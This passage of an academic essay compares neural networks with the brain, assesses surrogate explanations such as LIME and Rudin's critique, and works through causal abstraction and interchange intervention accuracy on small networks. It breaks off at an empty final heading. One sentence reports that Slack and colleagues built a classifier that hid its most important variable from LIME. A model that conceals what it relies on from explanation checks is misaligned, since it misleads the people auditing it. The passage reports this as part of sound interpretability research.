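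Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, tested several kinds of mapping on recordings from 31 mice and on human brain scans. A good mapping should match the same area across individuals and distinguish different areas. Methods that tried to pair individual neurons or scan locations did worse at both than weighted sums. In the human data, weighted sums with mostly zero weights also did worse than ordinary ones.

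That result counts against Prince and colleagues' suggestion that sparse, positive weights reveal what a region does. But the two tests may measure different things, since predicting one person's scans from another's does not show which activity the rest of the brain uses.

Thobani and colleagues also require the mapping to work in both directions. Suppose a network has 100 units that behave like the brain's neurons and 900 that respond to things the brain doesn't respond to. The network could predict the brain perfectly if the mapping gave the 900 a weight of zero, but the brain could not predict most of the network. In the human data, the candidate networks predicted the brain about equally well, but the brain was clearly better at predicting those whose training had encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do in the visual cortex. However, researchers record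 only a sample of the brain's activity, so a unit with no apparent counterpart may have one that they missed.

A network that met the standard in both directions could still make the same error about every monkey. For example, it might never respond to electrical sockets that look like faces. Monkeys, by contrast, may differ from one another in many small, unrelated ways. An average correlation would not distinguish these differences from the network's consistent error. To detect that error, researchers would have to check whether the network's mistakes recur from one animal to the next.

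### When differences between people are not noise

In *Beyond the Platonic Brain*, Viola (2020) criticises neuroscientists for treating differences between people as noise. Researchers exclude unusual brains, average the rest, and describe the result as "the" brain, which Viola calls the "Platonic Brain". Yet some of these differences are in how the brain is organised. Written words activate part of the left visual cortex in people who can read but not in people who can't. In blind people, areas that normally handle vision respond to Braille and speech.

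Viola discusses a defence by the neuroscientist Richard Henson, who argued that scans would not give reliable averages if organisation varied dramatically from person to person. But a stable mixture of types would also give reliable averages. Suppose half of all people are keen birdwatchers whose face area responds strongly to birds, while in everyone else it does not respond to birds at all. Every large sample would show a moderate average response to birds, even though nobody in it has a moderate response.

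Cao and Yamins avoid part of this problem by mapping a network onto each individual separately, but their standard still depends on which people researchers compare. Suppose that birdwatchers' brains predict one another with a correlation of 0.8, as do the brains of people who ignore birds, but that the correlation between the groups is only 0.6. If the groups are equally large, random pairs will average 0.7. The real difference in organisation between the groups thus makes the test easier, and a network that scores 0.7 with everyone would pass, even though members of each group predict one another better than the network predicts them.

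Viola's remedy is to tie claims about an area's function to particular populations, such as people with a certain kind of expertise. If researchers computed the standard within each group, it would return to 0.8 and the network would fail to meet it. But they would first need to know which groups to look for, and they could not learn that from an overall score.

### Better classifiers are no longer better models

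For several years, networks that classified pictures better also predicted brain activity better. Critics doubted that this meant the networks saw as people do. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) summarises the 2023 objections of Bowers and colleagues, who questioned whether biological vision is optimised for classifying objects and argued that a network can look similar to the brain while relying on different features.

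*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports behavioural evidence for the second point. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a photograph they found most useful for recognising the object in it. The researchers compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match explained about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

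The scores for predicting IT show a similar reversal. Linsley and colleagues report that networks improved as models of IT until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of photograph classification, and then got worse. A 2023 network that classified pictures better than people did matched IT no better than a small 2019 network.

Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and found a plateau. They fitted curves to the scores, with C as the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

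brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

By these formulas, increasing the computation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations would raise the behaviour score from 0.54 to 0.73 but the brain score only from 0.45 to 0.47. A curve of this shape can level off but cannot fall, so the formula itself is not evidence against the decline that Linsley and colleagues describe. Their networks also differed in training methods and data, which may explain part of the disagreement.

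Gokce and Schrimpf find behaviour becoming more human when they compare which objects networks and primates confuse with one another. Linsley and colleagues find it becoming less so when they compare which parts of a picture each uses. Both findings can be true, because a network could confuse dogs with wolves as often as people do but base its guesses on snow in the background. For anyone who wants to explain how people recognise objects, the difference in which parts of the picture are used matters more than the similar mistakes.

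The mismatch can be reduced. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the regions that people had highlighted, the networks predicted IT better. This suggests that the most accurate classifiers had become worse models of the brain partly because of the features they relied on. Such gains still need checking in other ways, because *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) warns that models with similar scores do not necessarily capture the same aspects of the brain's responses.

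### Whether the network is only an analogy

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta raises a more basic objection in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). She argues that neuroscientists have to simplify the brain because it is so complex, but go wrong when they mistake the simplification for the brain itself. On her view, a neural network is a partial analogy for the visual system, and even a very good score would not make it a literal description.

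Chirimuuta had earlier argued, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018), that accurate prediction and understanding do not always go together. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the calculation. One of her examples is a method for inferring from activity in the motor cortex which way someone intends to move an arm. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction, that its firing varies with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one, and that preferred directions are evenly spread.

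This model makes it easy to see that a neuron that prefers rightward movement will fire less as the intended direction turns upwards. Researchers used the method for nearly three decades, although they now think that both the cosine rule and the even spread are false. Newer methods predict better, but it is harder to see how they produce their results. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding often comes from idealisations rather than from the most accurate model available. If she is right, a network could top every ranking and still give neuroscientists little understanding of vision.

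Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees that computational models simplify, but denies that this makes them mere analogies. A pocket calculator literally computes, if anything does. Yet saying that it computes addition is an idealisation, because addition covers every pair of numbers and a calculator can handle only those with a limited number of digits. Sprevak's other example is software. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code for the machine, may reorder the steps or replace a calculation with a table of stored answers. People still treat the programmer's code as a literal description of what the computer does, at the right level of detail.

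Chirimuuta accepts that a system may be computing even if describing it that way simplifies it. But people design calculators so that their causal structure fits the arithmetic closely enough, and she sees no reason to assume that evolution works the way engineering does. Sprevak answers that evolution might have produced the same fit, because animals must solve well-defined problems to survive and evolution favours brains that can solve them. Chirimuuta replies that software in digital computers is independent of hardware, whereas function in living things depends heavily on structure, as a protein's function depends on how it folds.

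Sprevak's examples show that a brain could literally compute something even if every model of it is idealised. They do less to show that the brain goes through the same stages as a network. If a compiler replaces a calculation with a lookup table, the programmer's code still gives the right answers but describes steps that the machine never takes. Cao and Yamins's account requires the stages to match, and only recordings and interventions can show whether they do.

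In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor asks why leaving things out should make a network "very different" from a brain. A tourist map omits most of a town but still shows the famous landmarks in roughly the right places. Chirimuuta answers that standard networks lack several features that matter for cognition. Their units have no anatomy, and the networks learn only by changing the strength of connections and leave out the brain's chemistry.

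She ties explanation to what scientists can understand, and doubts that anyone can make sense of relationships in more than about ten dimensions. The brain processes that matter for a task probably have more than that, so she expects partial explanations but no single theory of how the brain produces cognition. Figdor is not convinced that people must be able to understand an explanation. Without that condition, a network too complicated for anyone to follow could still count as an explanation.

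Chirimuuta's list shows that brains and networks differ, but not that each difference matters for everything we might want to explain. Cao and Yamins make a similar point when they say that nobody expects a drug to affect a network as it affects a brain. That difference is a serious defect in a model of the drug's effects, but it may not matter in a model of how people recognise a chair at a glance.

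Figdor thinks the key question is which omitted features matter, and why. For rapid recognition, researchers can investigate this by adding a feature to a network and checking whether the network then predicts the brain's responses, or the effects of damage, more accurately. Feedback connections are a good feature to test, because Cao and Yamins think networks will probably need them to predict one monkey's brain responses as well as another monkey's responses do.

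## Simple surrogate models of opaque classifiers

Cao and Yamins use artificial networks to model the brain, but when a bank uses a network to approve or refuse loans, the network itself needs explaining. This network is a *classifier*, a program that assigns each input to a category. It is opaque because its decisions depend on so many weights that even its developers can't say why it refused a particular person. One common remedy is to fit a much simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to the classifier's outputs. The surrogate might be a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few variables. People read it and infer that the classifier depends on the same variables.

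A global surrogate approximates the classifier for all inputs, and a local one does so only for inputs similar to a particular case. The people who build either kind know that the classifier doesn't work so simply.

### How LIME explains one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced an influential local method called LIME. To explain how a classifier sorted one message, LIME works as follows:

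1. It makes many copies of the message and deletes some words from each at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability that the classifier gives to the category.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original message.
4. It fits a weighted sum that uses only a few words.
5. It shows the user those words and their weights.

If f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) the surrogate's output and π(z) the copy's closeness to the original, the fourth step looks for the g that minimises:

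Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

Suppose a classifier gives a message a probability of 0.9 of being about atheism. Deleting the word "Posting" lowers this to 0.4, deleting "Host" lowers it to 0.8, and deleting both lowers it to 0.3. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, this surrogate matches all four results:

g = 0.3 + 0.5 × Posting + 0.1 × Host

These probabilities are invented, but the words come from a real case. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It sorted 94% of new messages correctly, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. When people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to choose which words to remove, the classifier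 improved greatly, which suggests that the words had affected its decisions.

A weighted sum can't capture how the effect of one word depends on another, as with "not" and "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no simple surrogate that fits if the classifier behaves irregularly for very similar inputs. LIME can at least measure how well the surrogate fits the altered copies of the input, and report a poor fit to the user.

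### Rudin's argument that surrogates must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" for some inputs, because a readable surrogate that always matched the classifier could replace it. Rudin concludes that people can't trust a surrogate that disagrees with the classifier 10% of the time, and therefore can't trust the classifier either.

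*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes newer mathematical results that support her. For most non-trivial models, finding a readable explanation that matches the model exactly would take an impractical amount of computation.

But a surrogate that is wrong about some cases may still be right about the one in question. A local surrogate could match the classifier for every application similar to one person's and be useless for everyone else, so the bank would still need the classifier. The bank can also run both models on each application and discard the surrogate wherever their outputs differ.

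Explanations are harder to check when the two models' outputs agree. Rudin's more serious point is that a surrogate can give the same outputs as the classifier while using completely different variables. A surrogate's *fidelity*, how often the outputs match, therefore doesn't establish its *faithfulness*, how closely its explanations match what the classifier does internally. If a surrogate has 90% fidelity, at least 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the true share could be much higher.

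Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The model depended on age, criminal history and race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data. If COMPAS scores fall steeply through people's twenties and then level off, a straight line for age will fit badly, and a term for race may compensate for some of the error.

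ProPublica's model could still accurately describe how scores differ between groups, which matters for judging whether the system is fair. But it doesn't show that a defendant's score would change if COMPAS received a different entry for race and everything else stayed the same. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions".

Rudin mainly advises using interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. In such cases nobody needs a surrogate, but many developers believe that opaque networks are much more accurate at tasks such as translation, and those networks would still need explaining.

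### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that a surrogate computes something different from the classifier and doesn't always match its outputs, but he denies that this means surrogates provide little understanding. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and makes imperfect predictions, yet people learn something about gases from it. Fleisher therefore treats surrogates as idealised models of other models.

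Fleisher points to three benefits that surrogates share with scientific idealisations. They are simple enough to follow. They also show what makes no difference, as Strevens thinks the gas law does. When LIME explains how a network classified a picture of a cat, it greys out the parts that didn't matter. Finally, they focus on one causal pattern at the expense of others, as Potochnik allows idealisations to do. LIME tests only small changes to a loan application, so it may leave out existing debts even if a huge change in them would reverse the decision. Fleisher thinks this suits applicants, who are more likely to be able to make small changes.

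These benefits do not distinguish good surrogates from bad ones. A surrogate that uses the wrong variable can be just as simple, and it will flag the right variable as irrelevant. Fleisher treats the three features only as evidence, which counts if the model also succeeds in other ways. He wants scientists to judge surrogates as they judge other models, by their fit with data, predictions and explanatory power. He admits that many current surrogates may fail, partly because different methods often identify different variables as most important to the same decision. He concludes only that there is no objection in principle to using surrogates.

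Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also treats surrogates as idealisations but is less optimistic about the existing ones. She compares them to a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption simplified the calculation, but it led the model to attribute too much of the pollution to farms.

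Sullivan considers two tests, based on Strevens's account. A surrogate passes the first if it gives the same output as the classifier for every input. In a 2019 comparison, the best method approached only 85% agreement, and LIME often did worse. A surrogate passes the second if removing any combination of the variables it treats as irrelevant leaves the classifier's decision unchanged. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test. She adds that physicists know where the gas law is false, but most people who receive an explanation from a surrogate do not know where the surrogate is false.

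### Two surrogates for one loan classifier

An invented example shows why the second test matters. A bank's classifier has approved 600 loan applications and refused 400. It adds an adjustment between −3 and 3 to the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if the total is at least 30. It calculates the adjustment in a complicated way from work history and debts. It does not use postcodes, but most of the people with higher incomes live in the north of the town.

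One surrogate approves everyone who earns at least £30,000, and the other approves everyone with a northern postcode. Each matches the classifier's decision on 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

One applicant earns £24,000, lives in the south and has an adjustment of −2, so her total is 22. The table shows what happens if parts of her application change while her work history and debts stay the same.

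| Change | Classifier | Income surrogate | Postcode surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses (22) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Income rises to £36,000, same postcode | Approves (34) | Approves | Refuses |
| Moves north, same income | Refuses (22) | Refuses | Approves |
| Income rises to £36,000 and moves north | Approves (34) | Approves | Approves |
| Income rises to £31,000, same postcode | Refuses (29) | Approves | Refuses |

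She can use the income surrogate to see that moving would not change the decision. She can also use it to predict the effect of a change in income, provided that her new income is below £27,000 or at least £33,000. Between those figures the decision may depend on the adjustment, which the surrogate omits, so it is wrong in the last row. The postcode surrogate is right in that row only because it does not use income.

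The postcode surrogate can't answer either of her questions, but it can suggest what the classifier probably decided for someone known only to live in the south. If 400 of the applicants live there and the classifier refused 375 of them, predicting "refused" is right about 94% of the time. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) argues that different kinds of explanation suit different goals, and someone who only wants to forecast decisions might be content with postcodes. But those forecasts can become less accurate when people move. If 100 of the refused southerners moved north and applied again with the same incomes, the classifier would refuse them again. The postcode surrogate's agreement with the classifier would drop from 95% to 85%, while the income surrogate's would stay at 95%.

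*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate that should answer a chosen set of causal questions, with a stated measure of error. If the questions are too limited, incompatible explanations can score equally well. Here, the two surrogates score equally well on questions about the existing applicants, but not on a question about changing someone's income.

Sullivan's second test also distinguishes the two surrogates. The income surrogate omits the adjustment, but setting the adjustment to zero for everyone would change only 50 of the classifier's decisions. The postcode surrogate omits income, which is clearly relevant, because setting everyone's income to £35,000 would turn all 400 refusals into approvals.

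This example is consistent with Fleisher's view. He thinks an explanation gives information about causal patterns, which concern what happens when someone changes one variable and holds others fixed. The postcode surrogate gives no such information about how the classifier uses income. But the example shows that "fit with data" has to include data from changed applications, because 95% agreement on real ones isn't enough.

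LIME would probably avoid the mistake about postcodes, because it changes the inputs and could vary income and postcode separately. Outsiders usually can't do this with a commercial program like COMPAS, because they have only a record of its past decisions. But LIME's invented applications can combine income, debt and postcode in unrealistic ways, and a classifier may treat these applications differently from real ones. Sullivan reports that Slack and colleagues hid the most important variable from LIME.

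A bad surrogate can also cost people money. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) proves that a surrogate must not overstate what people would gain under the real model if it is to avoid harming those who act on it. Someone who followed the postcode surrogate might pay to move north and still not get the loan. The income surrogate could also harm the applicant in the table if they took a second job to reach £31,000.

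### Explaining the classifier and explaining the world

Another objection concerns variables that matter to a classifier but have no direct connection with what it predicts. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the example of age in a model of loan default. Suppose people's savings reflect both their thrift, which affects whether they repay, and their age, which does not. A classifier could estimate someone's thrift by subtracting the savings typical of their age from their actual savings. Age would then affect its decisions, even if older people defaulted no more often than younger ones.

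*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* criticises methods such as LIME because they may report that age is important in predicting default. That report would be correct about the classifier, and would mislead only someone who took it to explain why people default. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between explaining a model and explaining the world for scientists who use opaque models. A faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, which can suggest hypotheses about the world, but scientists need other evidence to support them.

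*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME explanation challenges only an approximation that a different system built, not the classifier. This is a good objection to the postcode surrogate, since showing that the bank had the wrong address would not change its decision. It is weaker against the income surrogate, because if tests confirm that the classifier relies on income, an applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly has good reason to ask for a new decision.

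*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* also holds that explanations of similar cases can differ dramatically, and that this is unavoidable when a simple model replaces a complex one. That seems too strong, because a global surrogate such as the income rule gives everyone the same explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, attributes some of LIME's instability to random sampling, which can produce different explanations of the same decision on different runs. Using more samples should reduce this instability. Explanations may also differ because the classifier treats two similar applicants differently, in which case they should differ.

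Even the income surrogate does not show the steps by which the classifier reaches a decision. To find those steps, researchers would have to change values inside the classifier, as with the two multiplication programs.

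## Measuring approximate structural fit in a small network

Researchers can change values inside a network to test whether a simple model describes the network's internal steps. They have used this test to define *causal abstraction* and a score called *interchange intervention accuracy*. In a very small network, we can count every case by hand and see what the score misses.

### Three gates and thirteen units

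In one task, a participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, because the objects match within each pair. It is also yes if one pair is a diamond and a square and the other is a smiling face and a frowning face, because neither pair matches. If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smiling face and a frowning face, the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report that humans and chimpanzees can do this task, although chimpanzees and two-year-old children need symbols to help them. Pigeons have not managed it. Some researchers argued that the task requires symbolic thought and that neural networks could not learn it in a general way.

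The obvious method uses three comparisons. Let each object be 0 or 1, and let a gate return 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Two gates compare the objects within each pair, and a third compares their results:

B₁ = same(x₁, x₂)

B₂ = same(x₃, x₄)

C = same(B₁, B₂)

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a network of 13 units that solves the task. Four units hold the objects, two hidden layers have four units each, and one unit gives the output. The first hidden layer measures the gap between the objects in each pair:

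h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The gap in the first pair is d₁ = h₁ + h₂, and the gap in the second is d₂ = h₃ + h₄. Two units in the second hidden layer hold d₁ and d₂. The other two hold d₁ − d₂ and d₂ − d₁, with 0 in place of any negative value, so they add up to the difference between the gaps. The output unit takes that difference and subtracts 0.99 times each gap:

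y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

An output of 0 means "yes, the same relation", and anything above 0 means "no".

| Objects within the pairs | Difference between gaps | Sum of gaps | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same in one only | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different in both | 0 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The last two output weights have to be −0.99 for the example to work. If they were +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "no".

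### What causal abstraction requires

The three-gate model has far fewer parts than the network, so we need a rule for matching them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a general theory, which applies to this network as follows:

1. Assign a group of units to each variable in the model. B₁ gets h₁ and h₂, B₂ gets h₃ and h₄, and C gets the output unit. The second hidden layer remains unassigned.
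2. Give a rule for translating each group's activity into a value of its variable. B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.
3. Set a group of units to some new activity, make the matching change in the model, and run both.
4. Translate the network's new state and compare it with the model's.

The model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every matching change. In symbols, τ(run(Nᵢ)) = run(M_ω(i)), where N is the network, M is the model and i is the change to the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the model's states, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the model.

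These changes use only activity that some input produces. If someone set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, which no pair of objects does, the rule would count the pair as the same, but the network would treat it as different.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such matching combines three operations: ignoring some variables, grouping others, and treating several values as one. Here we ignore the second hidden layer, group h₁ with h₂, and treat the pairs (1,0) and (0,1) both as "different". All three operations are abstractions, not idealisations. Causal abstraction therefore makes Kaplan and Craver's demand for a matching mechanism precise, and allows one variable to stand for several parts.

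### Swapping values between inputs

An *interchange intervention* replaces the activity of some units on one input with their activity on another. Suppose the network is processing (1,1) and (0,1), for which the correct answer is "no". We replace the values of h₁ and h₂ with the values they have when the first pair is (1,0). Both gaps are now 1, so the answer changes to "yes". The three-gate model predicts this because its first comparison changes from "same" to "different" and now matches the second.

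*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the model predicts. There are 16 possible inputs, so we can swap the first comparison in 16 × 16 = 256 ways, counting swaps of an input with itself. The network gives the predicted answer in all 256 cases.

Correct answers alone would not guarantee this. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the task, in which one unit stores whether the first pair is the same and a second unit computes the whole answer directly from the four objects. The circuit is right for all 16 inputs, but only the second unit affects the output, so swapping the first unit's value never changes the answer. The circuit therefore agrees with the three-gate model only when the two inputs have the same result for the first pair. This is true of 128 of the 256 swaps, an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than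 guessing.

### Two networks that score 75%

Now suppose that h₁ is stuck at 0. The network then treats the pair (1,0) as "same", because h₁ and h₂ are both 0. It answers incorrectly for the four inputs that begin with (1,0) and correctly for the other 12. A swap disagrees with the model whenever the first comparison comes from one of those four inputs, which happens in 4 × 16 = 64 swaps. The other 192 agree, so the accuracy is 75%.

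The errors would be more scattered in a hypothetical network where the units for the first comparison keep a copy of both objects, and later units misread that pair whenever it is identical to the second pair.

| First pair | The damaged network is wrong | The other network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Never | If the second pair is (0,0) |
| (0,1) | Never | If the second pair is (0,1) |
| (1,0) | Always | If the second pair is (1,0) |
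| (1,1) | Never | If the second pair is (1,1) |

This network also gets four inputs wrong. A swap combines the first pair of one input with the second pair of another, and those two pairs are identical in 64 of the 256 swaps. The network's accuracy is therefore also 75%.

But the model is much more useful for the damaged network. If we set aside the inputs that begin with (1,0), the model correctly predicts all 144 swaps among the other 12. Setting aside the four inputs that the other network gets wrong does not work as well. That network answers correctly when the pairs are (0,1) and (0,0), and when they are (1,1) and (0,1). But swapping the first comparison from the first of these inputs into the second combines (0,1) with (0,1), and the network then answers incorrectly. The largest set of inputs with no wrong swaps for this network has only four inputs, for example those with (0,0) or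 (0,1) first and (1,0) or (1,1) second.

The three-gate model thus fits the damaged network exactly across a large region, and someone who knows the region can rely on the model there. The model is right equally often about the other network, but no large region is free of errors.

### Whether the damaged network makes a mistake

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case, in which a network almost fits the three-gate model but treats one mismatched pair as the same. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair, and that this helps explain its wrong answer. But a slightly different model would fit the network perfectly, and under that model the network has made no mistake. They connect this to a familiar question in the philosophy of science about when an approximation can explain better than a more accurate account.

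They mention possible reasons to prefer the less accurate model. It might be simpler and lead to better predictions, or the larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it.

Neither simplicity nor prediction is a reason to prefer the three-gate model here. In the damaged network only h₂ still works, and it rises above 0 only when x₂ is larger than x₁. Replacing the first gate with one that returns 1 when x₁ ≥ x₂ gives a model that is just as simple and fits all 256 swaps.

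The new model also predicts better when the objects are not limited to 0 and 1. If they are the digits 0 to 9, the damaged network treats (7,3) as the same and (3,7) as different. The new model predicts both correctly, but the original model gets (7,3) wrong. It makes the same error on all 45 of the 100 possible first pairs in which the larger digit comes first, so its accuracy drops from 75% to 55% if all pairs are equally common.

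The new model also explains the successes. For three of the four pairs of 0s and 1s, "at least as large" and "the same" agree, so the damaged network usually gets the right answer without checking for sameness. The pattern model of the fusiform face area has a similar advantage over the face model. The original gate would still be useful to an engineer who wanted to repair h₁, because it describes what the network is supposed to do.

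### Average error and worst error

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern defined abstraction exactly. They proposed an approximate version as the next step, because mappings between levels of description are usually only approximately correct. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern supplied one in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). They make matching changes to a detailed system and a simple model, and measure the distance between the results. One version of their definition uses the largest distance any change produces, so if this is below some limit α, the model is never off by more than α.

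The other version uses an expected distance. One change to the simple model may correspond to many changes in the detailed system, and experimenters often cannot tell which one they have made. If they know how likely each one is, they can average the distance over them. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern add that scientists often use a simple model to exclude rare cases, as when they apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium.

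The two versions suit different kinds of misfit. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong almost everywhere in a large container, so a worst-case limit of half a percent would describe its error well. The damaged network is exactly right for some inputs and completely wrong for others. If a right answer counts as a distance of 0 and a wrong one as 1, the network's largest distance is 1, the worst possible score, and its average distance is 0.25.

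Both numbers are the same for the damaged network as for the one with scattered errors, but averaging separately for each change to the model distinguishes the two networks. Across all suitable swaps, the damaged network is never wrong when we set the first comparison to "same", but is wrong half the time when we set it to "different". The network with scattered errors is wrong a quarter of the time in both cases.

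The average also depends on how common each input is. If (1,0) is the first pair in only 1% of the inputs that supply the swapped values, the damaged network's accuracy is 99%, even though the network has not changed and the model still wrongly explains every answer that depends on (1,0).

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that to measure approximate fit, a researcher has to choose a distance measure, a probability for each intervention and a way of summarising the results, such as an average or a maximum. Interchange intervention accuracy uses one combination of these choices. They also treat LIME's fidelity as a special case, in which researchers change only the inputs and compare only the outputs.

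### Using different models for different inputs

Another response to partial fit is to use each causal model only where it works. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed this idea using GPT-2 small, an early language model that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They wanted to know how much of the sum the network had computed at each of its 12 layers.

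Suppose the network is adding 3 + 5 + 2, and a researcher swaps in part of a layer's activity from 4 + 1 + 9. If that part stores only the first number, the answer should become 4 + 5 + 2 = 11. If it stores the sum of the first two, the answer should be (4 + 1) + 2 = 7, and if it stores the whole sum, the answer should be 14. Pîslar and colleagues tested seven models of what the part stores, one for each number, one for each pair of numbers and one for the total.

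The models that keep the three numbers separate fitted well up to layer 4. By layer 11 the network had finished the sum. Between these layers, the model that starts by adding the first two numbers was more accurate than those that start with a different pair, but it fitted only partially. The model with a single variable for the total was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it has no steps between the three numbers and their sum, so we can learn very little from its accuracy about how the network adds.

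Pîslar and colleagues inferred that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore built combined models that choose a simple model according to the input, and they allowed some inputs to be assigned to a model with no internal steps. They measured a combination's *strength* by how many inputs it assigns to models with internal steps, and its faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. Increasing strength tends to reduce faithfulness, because each added input is another chance for the model to be wrong. On the addition task and a logic task, combined models explained more inputs than single models did at every level of faithfulness.

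These two measures also distinguish the two networks that score 75%. If we accept 75% faithfulness, we can use the three-gate model for all 16 inputs in both networks. If we require perfect faithfulness, we can use it for 12 inputs in the damaged network but only four in the other.

A combined model could be used to excuse failure, because someone could get a perfect score with any model by first seeing which inputs it gets wrong and then assigning them to the model with no steps. Reporting the strength shows how much this weakens the combined model, but not whether the division is real. The division in the damaged network is easy to defend, because the rule "unless the first pair is (1,0)" follows from the broken unit. Without such a reason, researchers can choose the division in advance and test it on new inputs.

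### When almost any algorithm fits

The small network has separate units for each comparison, which is unusual. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that an earlier study of a network trained on the sameness task found no groups of units that matched the gates. The study did find a match after rotating the network's activity, so that each comparison corresponded to a weighted sum of several units.

Suppose one unit holds B₁ + B₂ and another holds B₁ − B₂. Each unit mixes the two comparisons, but half the units' sum is B₁ and half their difference is B₂. A researcher can change B₁ from 0 to 1 without affecting B₂ by adding 1 to both units. Researchers often find the weights for combining units by training, adjusting them until the swaps produce the answers that the simple model predicts.

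A mapping that uses only weighted sums is *linear*. Many researchers also assume that language models store their features linearly, but causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends.
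2. Every layer has different activity for every input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions roughly explain why this is possible. If every input has its own pattern of activity, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the pattern and compute any value the algorithm would. After a swap, the mapping can select activity that leads to whatever output the algorithm would give. So the mapping itself can carry out the algorithm, even if the network uses a completely different method.

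The small network does not meet the second condition. Its hidden units have the same activity for (0,0) as for (1,1), so no mapping from that activity could distinguish the two inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models come close to meeting the condition. They also prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly meet it before training if we ignore rounding.

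Sutter and colleagues then trained mappings of increasing complexity. In one experiment, the network had learned the sameness task with each object described by four numbers. With linear mappings, the gates fitted the early layers much better than the third. With a complicated non-linear mapping, they fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer gave evidence of where the network makes its comparisons. Sutter and colleagues' most complex mapping reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network with random weights.

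They also tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. For "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. Even in untrained models, the swaps agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time. These models cannot do the task at all, so the perfect score must come from the mapping.

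### Testing a mapping on new inputs

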